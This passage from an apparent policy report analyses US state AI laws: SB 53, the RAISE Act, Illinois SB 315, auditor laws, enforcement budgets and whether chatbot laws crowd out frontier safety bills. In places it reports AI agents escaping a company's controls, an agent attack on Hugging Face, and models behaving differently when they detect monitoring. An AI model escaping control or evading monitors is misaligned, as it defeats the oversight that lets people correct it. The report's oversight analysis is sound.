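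Some opponents of state regulation accept the same facts. In his testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer warned Congress about a patchwork of state rules, but he also noted that some states influence national markets far more than others. He objected that lawmakers in Sacramento and Albany should not dictate AI policy for the whole country. His objection assumes that a few laws can matter more than hundreds of others.

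If the objection is right, SB 53, the first frontier safety law, brought most of the companies under regulation. New York and Illinois tripled the number of such laws but added few companies, since SB 53 already covered the main ones. Their laws contribute by adding duties. For example, the Illinois audit will examine how a developer follows its framework, and people in states without any frontier safety law will benefit if the audit uncovers a problem.

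The reply is that a disclosure duty can apply widely and still be weak, since a developer can follow a weak framework in all 50 states. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocate who helped shape the Illinois bill, told Dougherty that a company could pass the audit while its model was "still a risky thing to have out in the world". Wisor wants outside experts to evaluate the risks of models and judge whether the models are ready for release.

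Some narrow-harm laws can also have national reach, as frontier safety laws do. A company that redesigns its companion chatbot for California may well make the same change everywhere, and a developer that adds hidden marks to its images for one state has little reason to remove them for others. Weighting laws by reach would therefore give these laws more weight too. It would add much less weight to criminal deepfake laws, which make up a large part of the total, because they mostly punish individuals in one state.

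The objection is a convincing criticism of the 1% figure, because it establishes that the laws bind the right companies, which a count of statutes cannot capture. It is much less convincing as evidence that the companies' models are safer, since that depends on what the companies choose to put in their frameworks.

### Errors that distort the share

People who cite the number of state AI laws often give the number of bills. Hayden criticizes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, for citing 1,200 bills as evidence that states were heading in 50 different directions. Most bills fail, so the number of bills greatly exaggerates how much law companies have to obey. It also distorts the frontier-risk share, because dividing one law, SB 53, by the 1,136 bills on MultiState's November list gives 0.09%, about an eighth of the correct figure. A share of bills can be useful, but only if the numerator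 includes every frontier safety bill introduced, including those that failed.

Yearly and cumulative totals are easy to confuse because some are almost equal. In December 2025, Orrick had more than 160 state AI laws on its running list, while New York University counted 159 for 2025 alone. MultiState's total of 271 state actions on AI is also close to Hayden's 276 laws, but MultiState's total includes regulations and executive orders. The worst mistake is to mix yearly and cumulative totals in one fraction. For example, dividing three frontier safety laws from two years by the 109 laws from the first half of 2026 would give 2.8%, while the correct figure for the combined period is 1.1%.

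Counting the March 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act as a new frontier safety law would double the share for early 2026, from 0.9% to 1.8%. The amendment is probably among the 109 laws that Brennen counted. Steptoe's tracker lists the act under four bill numbers, because both the original and the amendment had companion bills, so counting bill numbers would give six frontier safety laws in the three states.

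### What share to expect

A small share is evidence of neglect only if there is reason to expect a larger one. Hayden counted 82 deepfake laws in 38 states from 2023 to 2025. The number is high partly because each state needs its own law, since a prosecutor in Ohio cannot charge someone under a Texas statute. Many states also have separate laws for images of children, images of adults and election material. AI in schools, hospitals and government offices likewise needs different rules from different agencies.

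If every state had enacted one frontier safety law by the end of 2025, Hayden's count would have risen from 276 laws to 324, and only 50 of them, or 15%, would have been frontier safety laws. The 48 extra laws would have added little safety, because very few companies build frontier models and most of them are already subject to SB 53.

If one well-designed law in a large state is enough, the right share could be below 1%. But a share that low would not prove that states have done enough, because one weak law would produce the same percentage as one strong law. A known danger that legislators left unaddressed would be better evidence of neglect. Possible examples are the lack of a duty to report escaped AI agents when nobody is hurt and the audit requirement that California and New York dropped.

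The existing laws can also become more important while the share stays the same. Crowell & Moring cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If these projections are right, the same three laws will cover many more models, even without similar laws in other states.

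## Whether narrow-harm laws build capacity for safety oversight

Some narrow-harm laws give states staff, auditors and information that could also help them oversee frontier developers, but most do not. The best evidence that they can help comes from California. Its attorney general started building an AI team while investigating sexual deepfakes, and nine months later sued OpenAI over agents that had escaped the company's control. New York City's law on hiring audits is evidence against this, because it produced few visible audits and was weakly enforced.

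### When capacity transfers

A narrow-harm law can help with frontier oversight when both involve the same institution, the same firms or the same skills. For example, an attorney general who sues a company over its chatbot may later enforce a frontier safety law against that company. An auditor who learns how to get a chatbot to give answers it is supposed to refuse can try the same methods on a model capable of giving detailed information about pathogens.

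Most deepfake laws have none of these links, since a local prosecutor can usually charge the person who made an image without contacting an AI developer. These laws made up almost half of the AI laws enacted in 2025, so a large part of state AI legislation adds almost nothing to frontier oversight.

A legislature can also create a job, a registry or a right to see documents without any official learning anything. Better evidence of capacity would be that the state has filled the job and the person in it has found a problem the company did not volunteer.

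### California's enforcement staff

California's budget papers show how many people the state planned to assign to its new AI laws. The table gives the governor's proposals for the fiscal year that began in July 2026. The figures come from the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) and a second agenda that covers the Department of Technology.

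| Law | Office | Positions | Funding, 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, frontier safety | Department of Justice | 8 | $2.2 million |
| SB 53, frontier safety | Office of Emergency Services | 2 | $618,000 |
| SB 53, frontier safety | Department of Technology | 1 | One manager's salary, plus $360,000 for temporary help and consultants |
| AB 853, labels on AI content | Department of Justice | 4 | $1.2 million |
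| AB 56, warnings on social media | Department of Justice | 2 | $595,000 |
| AB 979, AI and cybersecurity | Office of Emergency Services | 2 | $717,000 |
| AB 979, AI and cybersecurity | Department of Technology | 1, temporary | $408,000 |

SB 53 accounts for 11 positions, and the three narrower laws together account for nine. At the attorney general's Department of Justice, SB 53 adds twice as many positions as AB 853. A state that wants staff for frontier oversight can evidently get them more directly through a frontier safety law than through a labeling law.

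The Office of Emergency Services has 1,914 positions in the proposed budget. It would get only two to set up the channels for incident reports and confidential risk summaries from frontier developers, and three to help cities and counties plan for pets during evacuations. In 2025, the Assembly Appropriations Committee thought the office's work under SB 53 might cost in the low millions of dollars a year, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025).

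A Senate subcommittee voted 2–1 on May 28, 2026, to approve the SB 53 positions at both offices, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review. The budget papers do not specify how many of the Justice Department's eight positions are for lawyers and how many are for people who understand AI models. The manager at the Department of Technology would mainly coordinate with other agencies and help prepare the yearly report on whether SB 53's definitions need updating.

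The same budget includes a request for staff to fight illegal online gambling. The Justice Department expected two lawyers and a legal secretary to handle one or two of these cases at a time, each lasting about three years. At that rate, eight positions could support perhaps three to five cases at once. The department also planned to hire outside software consultants and expert witnesses for the gambling cases. If it does the same for AI cases, it will lose much of the technical knowledge when those people leave at the end of a case.

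The narrower laws can help pay for enforcement. Penalties from California's consumer protection cases go into a special fund, which would cover the positions for AB 853 and AB 56. But the state has lent much of the fund's money to its general budget. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review projected that the fund's balance would fall from $216 million in mid-2025 to $1.9 million in mid-2027. The SB 53 positions depend on the general budget, which must also fund schools and prisons.

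### From deepfakes to escaped agents

*California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported that in November 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. By February 2026, he was building an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program" while investigating xAI, whose chatbot Grok had produced sexualized images of adults and possibly children, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His office had sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January.

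Bonta started the program without a law requiring it. One bill that would have required it, SB 69, stalled in committee in August 2025. The bill would also have required an annual public report on the program's work, according to CalMatters (2025). Without such a report, outsiders cannot easily tell how many experts the office has hired or what they do.

In November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and other alleged losses of control. His office had learned of far more incidents than the company had publicly disclosed, so it was already using its capacity to oversee a catastrophic-risk problem. The office had investigated a narrow harm earlier that year, and it had started building its technical team by then.

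It is less clear that narrow-harm laws were responsible. SB 53 had also added positions to the office, and Bonta's suit rests on laws much older than any AI statute. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, told Reuters that harm from AI and social media was becoming a bigger fight than opioids. The comparison suggests attorneys general are using methods they learned in earlier consumer cases. Investigating deepfakes probably gave California's staff useful experience with an AI company, but the state might well have sued OpenAI without that experience.

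Bonta's office also has a source of information about OpenAI outside AI law, because it helped oversee the company's corporate restructuring in 2025. State authorities have since told OpenAI that they have an "ongoing interest" in the safety of its products.

### What the suits against OpenAI could reveal

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following a similar suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either aided or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

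The suits meet the shared-firms test because OpenAI is also a frontier developer. If the suits reach discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, the states could learn how the company makes safety decisions. For example, if the safety team had warned before a release that the model tended to agree with delusional users, the states' lawyers could ask who read the warning, whether that person could have delayed the release, what tests the company ran afterward, and why it released the model anyway.

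The answers would help anyone who later had to judge OpenAI's safety framework under SB 53. A company that ignores its staff's warnings about suicidal users may also ignore their warnings about biological weapons. Published frameworks describe what a company intends to do, while internal emails can show what it did under commercial pressure.

But discovery covers only what is relevant to the claims. In a case about teenagers and self-harm, a state has little reason to demand test results on pathogens or hacking. Courts often restrict how the parties can use confidential documents outside the case, so the lawyers may not be allowed to share what they learn with the office that reads incident reports. The cases could also settle before the states see much. So far the suits have given the states a chance to learn, but the allegations themselves show little about how OpenAI manages catastrophic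 risk.

### Enforcers in New York and Illinois

New York has put its frontier office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already examines banks and insurers. That experience is useful because both jobs involve judging whether a company's account of its own risks is credible. But the office made its first full-time hire only in 2026, and the attorney general's enforcement unit is just as new. Developers will pay for the program through their registrations, which gives it steadier funding than California's.

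Illinois separates its narrow-harm laws from frontier oversight more sharply. Complaints about hiring software go to the Department of Human Rights, while frontier developers report incidents to the emergency agency and the attorney general. Investigators who learn how hiring software scores people therefore work in a different agency from the officials who could use that experience on frontier models. The agencies could fix this cheaply by lending each other staff, but the state's frontier safety law does not depend on their doing so.

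### California's two laws on auditors

Illinois will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors from 2028, though hardly any firms have done such audits. California passed two laws in September 2026 that could help auditing firms develop. Both cover AI auditors in general, so they could link oversight of narrow harms to oversight of catastrophic ones.

SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the Government Operations Agency recognizes as having demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks (statute text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must write the application requirements and criteria by January 1, 2028, taking into account an auditor's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence. An auditor may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result.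 The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organization, for example over false statements or poor cybersecurity.

AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a system somewhat like the one for accountants. Auditors pay an annual fee, and the public can report misconduct. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The agency that runs the registry can remove auditors from it and refer them to the attorney general. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules, which will make it easier for accounting firms to enter the market.

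Neither law requires companies to get an audit. SB 813 expressly lets developers operate without one, and a covered audit checks only the controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law. A company might still want an audit because, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognized standard counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

SB 813 began as a much more ambitious bill about dangerous models. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves an early version in which the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. Each body would have needed a plan for specific dangers, including cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and models that act autonomously or escape. Developers of certified models would have had some protection in injury lawsuits.

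A later version created a state commission on AI standards and safety. In mid-2026, a covered audit could still mean an assessment against an "advanced safety standard", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and the state's task of writing such standards. The Business Software Alliance (2026) welcomed both changes. The final act still requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies, but auditors do not have to show that they can judge any particular catastrophic risk.

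The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the bill even after the amendments. It pointed out that the bill doesn't require auditors to have minimum experience, accreditation from a recognized body or independent validation of their methods. This criticism is fair because the state's approval could make a weak auditor look reliable. The association also argued that California should decide which AI uses need audits before creating a class of approved auditors. One advantage of approving auditors first is that a legislature can more easily require audits once there are firms to do them. OpenAI, which the association lists as a member, supported both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

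The timing limits how much California can help Illinois at first. Illinois's audit duty begins on January 1, 2028. California has until that day to publish its criteria and another year to open the registry, so firms that no state has approved will probably conduct the first Illinois audits. In later years, a developer could choose a California-designated organization for its Illinois audit, though Illinois does not require this.

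Demand for frontier auditors also depends on federal policy. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), Illinois lets developers follow a designated federal standard instead of the state's rules, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. This protects demand for auditors if Congress or a federal agency acts. The firm also thinks the audit requirement may make the Illinois act a more likely target for a federal challenge than the California and New York laws.

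### Connecticut and Virginia

WilmerHale describes California as the third state with an AI verification law, after Connecticut and Virginia, while Newsom's office called the two California laws first in the nation. They probably disagree about what the other states' laws do. The title Steptoe lists for Virginia's 2026 act assigns independent verification organizations to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, a legislative body. This suggests that the act calls for a study of the idea rather than a system for approving auditors.

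Connecticut's inclusion is harder to assess, and the duties it places on frontier developers concern whistleblowers, not audits. Neither Connecticut nor Virginia should count as having built auditing capacity until an official body has set criteria and approved an auditor. California hasn't done this yet either, but its agency is required to by a set deadline.

### A child-safety audit and a frontier audit

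California's SB 1119, the 2026 law on children and companion chatbots, may create work for AI auditors sooner than any frontier safety law in the state. The table compares its audit with the one in Illinois. The details of SB 1119 come mainly from Steptoe's August summary, written a month before the governor signed the bill.

| | California SB 1119 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Company under audit | Operators of companion chatbots | Large frontier developers |
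| Harm | Harm to children who use the chatbot | Catastrophic risk |
| Company's own assessment | A comprehensive child-safety risk assessment every year | The risk assessments described in its framework |
| Subject of the audit | The chatbot's safety for children | Compliance with the framework and disclosure duties, and internal controls |
| Report to the attorney general | The auditor submits it | The developer sends a copy, which it may redact |
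| Private lawsuits over violations | Yes, by a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent | No |

The two audits apply to the same firm only when a large frontier developer runs its own companion service. A small company with an app built on someone else's model would face only the child-safety audit. Its auditor would learn how the app behaves but might never speak to the people who trained the model.

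The skills overlap more. A child-safety auditor might open accounts as a 13-year-old, hold a thousand conversations and count the replies with sexual content. The auditor could then compare the count with the company's risk assessment and ask why the company's tests missed the problem. A frontier auditor also has to collect evidence, check it against the company's account and resist pressure from the client paying for the audit. Much of the Illinois audit is this kind of work, because the auditor has to check whether a developer followed its own plan. A good child-safety auditor could learn to do it fairly quickly.

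The overlap would shrink if a state asked auditors to judge whether a model is safe. The Illinois audit doesn't require that judgment, which is partly why it is easy to staff. An ordinary adult can recognize a sexual message to a child, but only a specialist can tell whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work, and the specialist may need a secure place to check.

California's reporting rule is better in one respect. The auditor sends the child-safety audit to the state's attorney general, while in Illinois the audited company sends the attorney general a redacted copy of the frontier audit. Illinois could have auditors send the frontier audit themselves without changing what they examine.

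### New York City's hiring audits

New York City tried to create a market for AI audits before any state did, and the results are discouraging. Its Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year by comparing how often it selects people of different sexes and races. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that the tool is being used. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023.

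For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because the rules cover only tools that largely determine a decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool qualifies. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or is not covered by it.

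*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with people who worked under the law. They found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors, and that there was no agreement on how to do the audits or who was qualified to do them. SB 813 and AB 1405 address who counts as a legitimate auditor, but they don't give auditors access to data that a company wants to withhold.

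The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement is the clearest measure of capacity in practice. The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had the legal power to enforce the law and had checked for violations, but it missed most of the potential cases the auditors found.

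The department also relied on complaints and received only two in about two years, perhaps because job applicants rarely know that a program scored them. When the Comptroller's auditors tested the city's complaint line, three-quarters of their calls never reached the right department.

Frontier safety laws should avoid some of these failures. Only a handful of companies meet the computing power and revenue thresholds for large frontier developers. An Illinois official could check in an afternoon whether each of them has published an audit, while New York City has many thousands of employers to check. A frontier developer would also find it harder to argue that the law does not apply to it.

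Poor quality is likely to be a worse problem for frontier audits. New York City officials missed potential violations that other auditors found with ordinary checks. A weak test for biological risk would be much harder to spot, and redactions in a frontier audit could hide the evidence. The city's experience suggests that states will get audits from the companies required to provide them, but that officials probably won't notice a bad one unless they hire people who know what to look for.

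### Information a safety office could use

Many narrow-harm laws produce information about AI systems, but most of it either goes to offices with no role in frontier oversight or describes harms too different from catastrophic ones to help with that oversight. The table shows some of the more promising sources in California.

| Source | Who receives it | Possible use in frontier oversight |
|---|---|---|
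| Child-safety audits under SB 1119 | Attorney general | Show whether a company's own tests find known problems |
| Yearly chatbot reports under SB 243, from July 2027 | Office of Suicide Prevention | Show how a company detects and handles dangerous conversations |
| Summaries of training data under AB 2013 | The public | Might suggest that a model has learned from specialized biological data |
| Inventory of high-risk systems in state agencies | Department of Technology, which reports to the legislature | Could show which public services depend on AI |
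| First drafts of AI-written police reports under SB 524 | Police departments | Almost none |

The child-safety audits are the most useful because they go to the attorney general, who enforces SB 53. If an auditor finds a serious fault that a developer's own assessment missed, the attorney general has a reason to examine that developer's catastrophic-risk assessment more closely. The reports on suicidal users could serve a similar purpose, but they go to a health office, and someone would have to send them to the attorney general.

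AB 2013, a 2024 law that took effect in January 2026, requires developers to disclose information about their training data, according to Cease and colleagues. A regulator may still learn little from this public information. For example, a summary that mentions scientific papers does not reveal whether the model can help someone make a weapon, though an official who already suspected this might use the summary to ask better questions.

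The Department of Technology is the right institution to keep the state inventory because it also recommends changes to SB 53's definition of a frontier model. If a model were involved in a serious incident, a good inventory would help the department warn the agencies that rely on that model. But no agency had reported a system by May 2025, so the inventory could not be used this way.

None of the narrow-harm laws in the table requires a company to report that a model escaped its controls, helped with a cyberattack or gave useful advice on a biological weapon. Frontier safety laws require some of these reports. Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois also requires developers to publish their summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments in a machine-readable format. This could make it easier for a small office to compare models and see when a company stopped reporting a test it used to run.

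### Biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks

Narrow-harm laws have come closest to building useful expertise in cybersecurity. California's AB 979 requires a playbook for sharing information about AI-related cyber threats across state government. The state's Cybersecurity Integration Center will write it, and the center is part of the Office of Emergency Services, which also receives frontier incident reports. If a developer reports an autonomous attack on a power company, the two people working on SB 53 could ask colleagues at the center what the attack means.

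The extra capacity is modest and partly temporary. Funding for the playbook at the Office of Emergency Services would fall from $717,000 to $463,000 in its second year. The Department of Technology's security office said its current staff could not both help with the playbook and monitor changing AI risks, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review. The people it hires would mainly learn to protect the state's own systems and would still need practice in measuring how much a new model helps an attacker.

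Laws on deepfakes, chatbots and hiring build almost no capacity to oversee biological risk. That work requires officials to judge whether a model's advice would get a beginner past the hard steps in a laboratory, and handling consumer complaints doesn't teach them how. AB 1864, California's law on screening DNA orders, could do more, since the Department of Justice included outside consultants in its estimate of the cost of enforcing the bill. Some of those consultants could presumably also review a frontier developer's biological risk assessment if the department asked.

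Loss of control is the risk furthest from what narrow-harm laws cover. A chatbot auditor reads a model's replies to users. To judge whether an agent could escape, an expert has to examine which computers it can reach, what its monitors record and whether it behaves differently when it detects monitoring. California may have to learn how to do this for its suit against OpenAI, because the state's lawyers will have to explain to a court how hundreds of agents got past the company's controls. If outside experts do most of that work, the state will have to hire some of them afterward to keep their expertise.

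## Whether narrow-harm laws crowd out frontier safety

There is little evidence that narrow-harm laws have kept states from passing frontier safety laws. All three states with frontier safety laws are among the five most active on AI. When Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee dropped frontier proposals in 2026, the best-documented cause was pressure from the White House. Narrow-harm laws could still hurt frontier safety laws indirectly by adding to the "patchwork" of state rules that federal politicians cite as a reason for preemption. But people who wanted to protect narrow-harm laws also helped defeat the broadest attempt at preemption so far.

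### The argument for crowding out

The argument rests on three premises:

1. Legislators have limited time and limited political credit, meaning the goodwill they can spend on getting a bill passed.
2. Narrow-harm laws use up much of both.
3. Without the narrow-harm laws, states would have passed more frontier safety laws, or stronger ones.

State legislatures have limited time for bills. Utah's 2026 session was over by March 6, and Texas holds a regular session only every other year. In Nebraska, each senator can name one priority bill per session, which improves its chances of a debate, so a senator who chooses a chatbot bill can't also choose a frontier bill. LegiScan's *NE LB1083* shows that Senator Tanya Storer chose a frontier bill in 2026.

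It is harder to show that narrow-harm laws take time or credit that frontier bills needed. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan wrote that chatbots and child safety "absorb the oxygen" in state capitols. Early in 2026 they counted more than 60 chatbot bills in 30 states, while at least a dozen states were considering rules for frontier models. These counts show what legislators preferred to work on, but not that this work displaced any frontier bill. The same article reports that policymakers had "doubled down" on scrutiny of frontier models.

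Popular narrow-harm laws also need little political capital to pass. Nebraska's chatbot law passed 49 to 0, according to BillSponsor's *Nebraska Nebraska Legislature Bill 525*. A frontier bill can need just as little, since the Illinois House passed SB 315 with no votes against it. California and New York each enacted a chatbot law and a frontier safety law in the same year.

The clearest case of a narrow subject taking time from a broader one comes from Congress. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled a committee session on AI legislation scheduled before the August 2026 recess because he wanted to focus on child safety. By September, Cruz was negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk, so the focus on child safety seems to have only delayed that work.

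The 2025 figures offer no support for the idea that narrow-harm bills crowd out frontier bills. Crowding out might make frontier bills fail unusually often, but they did not that year. Frontier models accounted for 2.9% of the subject labels that Gluck and colleagues gave to 2025 bills, or about seven bills. Two of those were presumably SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which both became law. By comparison, about 12% of all AI bills became law that year. Seven bills are too few for a reliable success rate.

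### The five busiest states

Five states took 98 of the 271 major AI actions that MultiState counted through the end of 2025, or 36%.

| State | AI actions through 2025 | Frontier safety law | Party in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 38 | SB 53 (2025) | Democratic |
| Texas | 16 | None | Republican |
| Illinois | 15 | SB 315 (2026) | Democratic |
| New York | 15 | RAISE Act (2025) | Democratic |
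| Utah | 14 | None; a bill stalled in 2026 | Republican |

Three of these five states have frontier safety laws, and none of the other 45 does. If three states were picked at random, the chance that all three would be in this group is about 1 in 2,000. If narrow-harm laws simply crowded out frontier safety laws, the busiest legislatures should be the least likely to pass them. The totals for California and New York include their own frontier safety laws, but subtracting one action from each makes little difference.

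States that pass few narrow-harm laws do not seem to pass frontier safety laws instead. Brennen counts 21 states that had enacted no AI laws in 2026 as of July 1. Only Illinois enacted a frontier safety law in 2026, so at least 20 of those 21 states did not. This comparison is rough because Texas and a few other states had no regular session that year, and California already had a frontier safety law.

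This evidence doesn't establish causation. California, Texas, New York and Illinois are among the six most populous states, and a large state with a well-staffed legislature can pass more laws of every kind. California is also home to most of the leading developers, so its legislators hear more about frontier models. All three states with frontier laws are under Democratic control. A state's size and politics could therefore lead it to pass both many narrow-harm laws and a frontier law, even if each narrow-harm law took a little time away from frontier safety.

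Texas shows how much political outlook affects whether legislators pursue frontier safety. Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican who sponsored the state's HB 149, told Bloomberg Government (*AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*, 2026) that the parties disagree about whether to regulate "what AI could theoretically do" or uses that are clearly unacceptable. He prefers the second approach. A legislator with that view would probably not write a frontier bill even if no other bills competed for time.

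The comparison also cannot rule out that California or New York would have passed a stronger law if legislators had worked on nothing else. But California's governor had vetoed a stronger bill, and New York's governor negotiated changes before signing the RAISE Act. These known reasons for the weaker texts have little to do with a lack of time.

### Utah's HB 286

Utah's HB 286 would have required the largest AI companies to publish plans for public safety and child protection, report incidents, and protect employees who raised concerns. Its sponsor, Representative Doug Fiefia, is a Republican in a Republican state, and a House committee supported the bill unanimously.

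On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah a memo against HB 286. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) gives its full argument in one sentence, calling the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. Utah's House majority leader then set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026).

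House Speaker Mike Schultz gave his own reason, saying he could understand federal concerns about states writing laws on national security, according to Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026). Republican leaders also worried that rules on AI development would drive companies to countries with laxer laws. Fiefia replied that HB 286 did not regulate development and only required companies to explain how they would keep people safe. Neither Schultz nor the White House said that the House was too busy with other AI bills.

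Fiefia was also sponsoring a bill on companion chatbots, and Schultz promised that the House would move forward with it. That bill passed the House 68 to 1 on February 20, but the Senate rejected it 12 to 15 on March 5, according to the Better Utah Institute's vote record. Neither the frontier bill nor the chatbot bill became law. Fiefia expects the debate to continue in 2027, perhaps with a stronger bill.

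### Nebraska and Tennessee

Storer's bill in Nebraska, LB 1083, combined duties on frontier developers with duties on large chatbot companies. Nobody testified against it at a hearing on February 9, 2026. According to the Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered*, Storer called the bill a "light approach" and said it complied with President Trump's executive order because the order lets states protect minors.

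Six weeks later, the committee replaced the entire text of LB 1083 with a different senator's bill on chatbots that imitate human relationships. The vote was 7 to 0, according to Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026). This is the closest any state has come to literal crowding out, because a narrow-harm bill took over a frontier bill's number, its place on the agenda and the benefit of its sponsor's priority.

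The committee statement gives no reason for the change. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) wrote to Storer on March 18 to oppose the bill, six days before the committee filed its amendment. White House officials had also spoken to lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to push for changes, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Political trouble over the frontier provisions is a more likely explanation than a lack of time, because a committee that ran out of time would have had no reason to write new chatbot provisions into the bill.

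The replacement, which would have let users sue chatbot companies, also failed when the legislature postponed it indefinitely on April 17. On the same day, the governor signed a milder chatbot act that only the attorney general can enforce. Google and two business groups had testified for that act, according to Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026). In Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Resolution 421* (2026), Storer and eight colleagues then proposed a study of what Nebraska should do about AI and public safety.

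Tennessee has the most explicit record of a frontier safety bill being narrowed to chatbots. Senator Ken Yager's bill originally resembled the California and New York laws, with added protections for children. On April 7 he told a committee that he had amended it "at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning. He said it no longer regulated companies simply for being frontier developers, "only chatbots." LegiScan's *TN HB1898* shows that the House passed its version of the narrowed bill 94 to 0 on April 16. BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* lists the Senate version as dead by April 24.

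Industry opposed the Tennessee bill as well. The trade association NetChoice argued that the bill's safety plans and quarterly reports were "squarely AI development regulation", which the White House wanted to reserve for the federal government. NetChoice also objected to the bill's provisions on chatbots and children, so it was not asking Tennessee to regulate those narrower harms instead.

Massachusetts and Michigan have also considered frontier bills without enacting them. A Massachusetts bill copied the California law. In Michigan, Republican Representative Sarah Lightner proposed outside audits, transparency rules and whistleblower protection (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Michigan's legislature is split between the parties, which makes any disputed bill harder to pass. White House pressure is less clearly documented for these two bills than for those in Utah and Tennessee.

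Narrow-harm bills ran into some of the same opposition. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted an AI bill of rights that included limits on the use of people's likenesses. It stalled after reported opposition from the White House (Pluribus News, *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure*). The speaker of the Florida House preferred to let federal regulators lead. The Senate passed the proposal again in a special session, but it died in the House (LexBlog, 2026).

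In Virginia, Democrats tabled or killed more than a dozen AI bills, partly because they feared losing federal broadband money. Brennen found no clear national pattern. States with no new AI laws by July stood to receive more broadband money on average than states with some, but adding California to the second group would reverse the difference. Still, in Virginia and Florida, federal pressure seems to have weakened support for narrow-harm bills as well as frontier bills. If both kinds of bill fail for the same reason, a state could drop its chatbot bills and still not pass a frontier law.

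### Chatbot rules as a substitute

The Nebraska and Tennessee cases suggest that the crowding-out argument is stronger when it rests on political cover rather than legislative time. A legislator facing opposing pressure from angry parents and the White House can vote for a chatbot bill and say that the state has acted on AI. Companies can support the milder bill and appear reasonable. Without the chatbot bill, legislators would find it more embarrassing to drop the frontier bill.

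The evidence fits this account fairly well. When leaders in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee gave up on frontier rules, they promised, substituted or kept chatbot rules. But there is no sign that the frontier rules would have survived if chatbot rules had not been available as a compromise. The White House called Utah's HB 286 unfixable rather than asking the state to narrow it, and legislators could have abandoned the bill without offering anything in return.

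Child safety also helped these bills get as far as they did. Fiefia drafted HB 286 with child safety groups as well as AI experts, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. On the House floor, he argued for it by telling the story of a teenager who had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. In Nebraska, the witnesses for a bill on biological weapons and escaped models included Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Nebraska Catholic Conference, which probably would not have testified for a bill about catastrophic risk alone.

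Combining the subjects worked better in Connecticut. Senator James Maroney's AI bills failed in 2024 and 2025 because the governor threatened to veto them. His successful 2026 bill combined whistleblower protection for employees of frontier developers with rules on chatbots and employment. The frontier provision may have passed because the other subjects were popular, although it was a small provision.

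However, opponents of a combined bill can cut out the frontier half and leave sponsors with a child-safety bill that is hard to vote against, as happened in Tennessee. Sponsors who expect this could write shared duties, such as publishing a safety plan and reporting incidents, into provisions that cover both kinds of risk. Removing the frontier duties would then also weaken protections for children.

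### Experiments on attention

Crowding out could also happen through public opinion. If news about deepfakes and chatbots made voters worry less about catastrophe, legislators would feel less pressure to pass frontier laws.

The best-known experiments tested the opposite direction, whether warnings about catastrophe distract the public from present problems such as bias. This is a common criticism of people who give such warnings. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) describes three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits.

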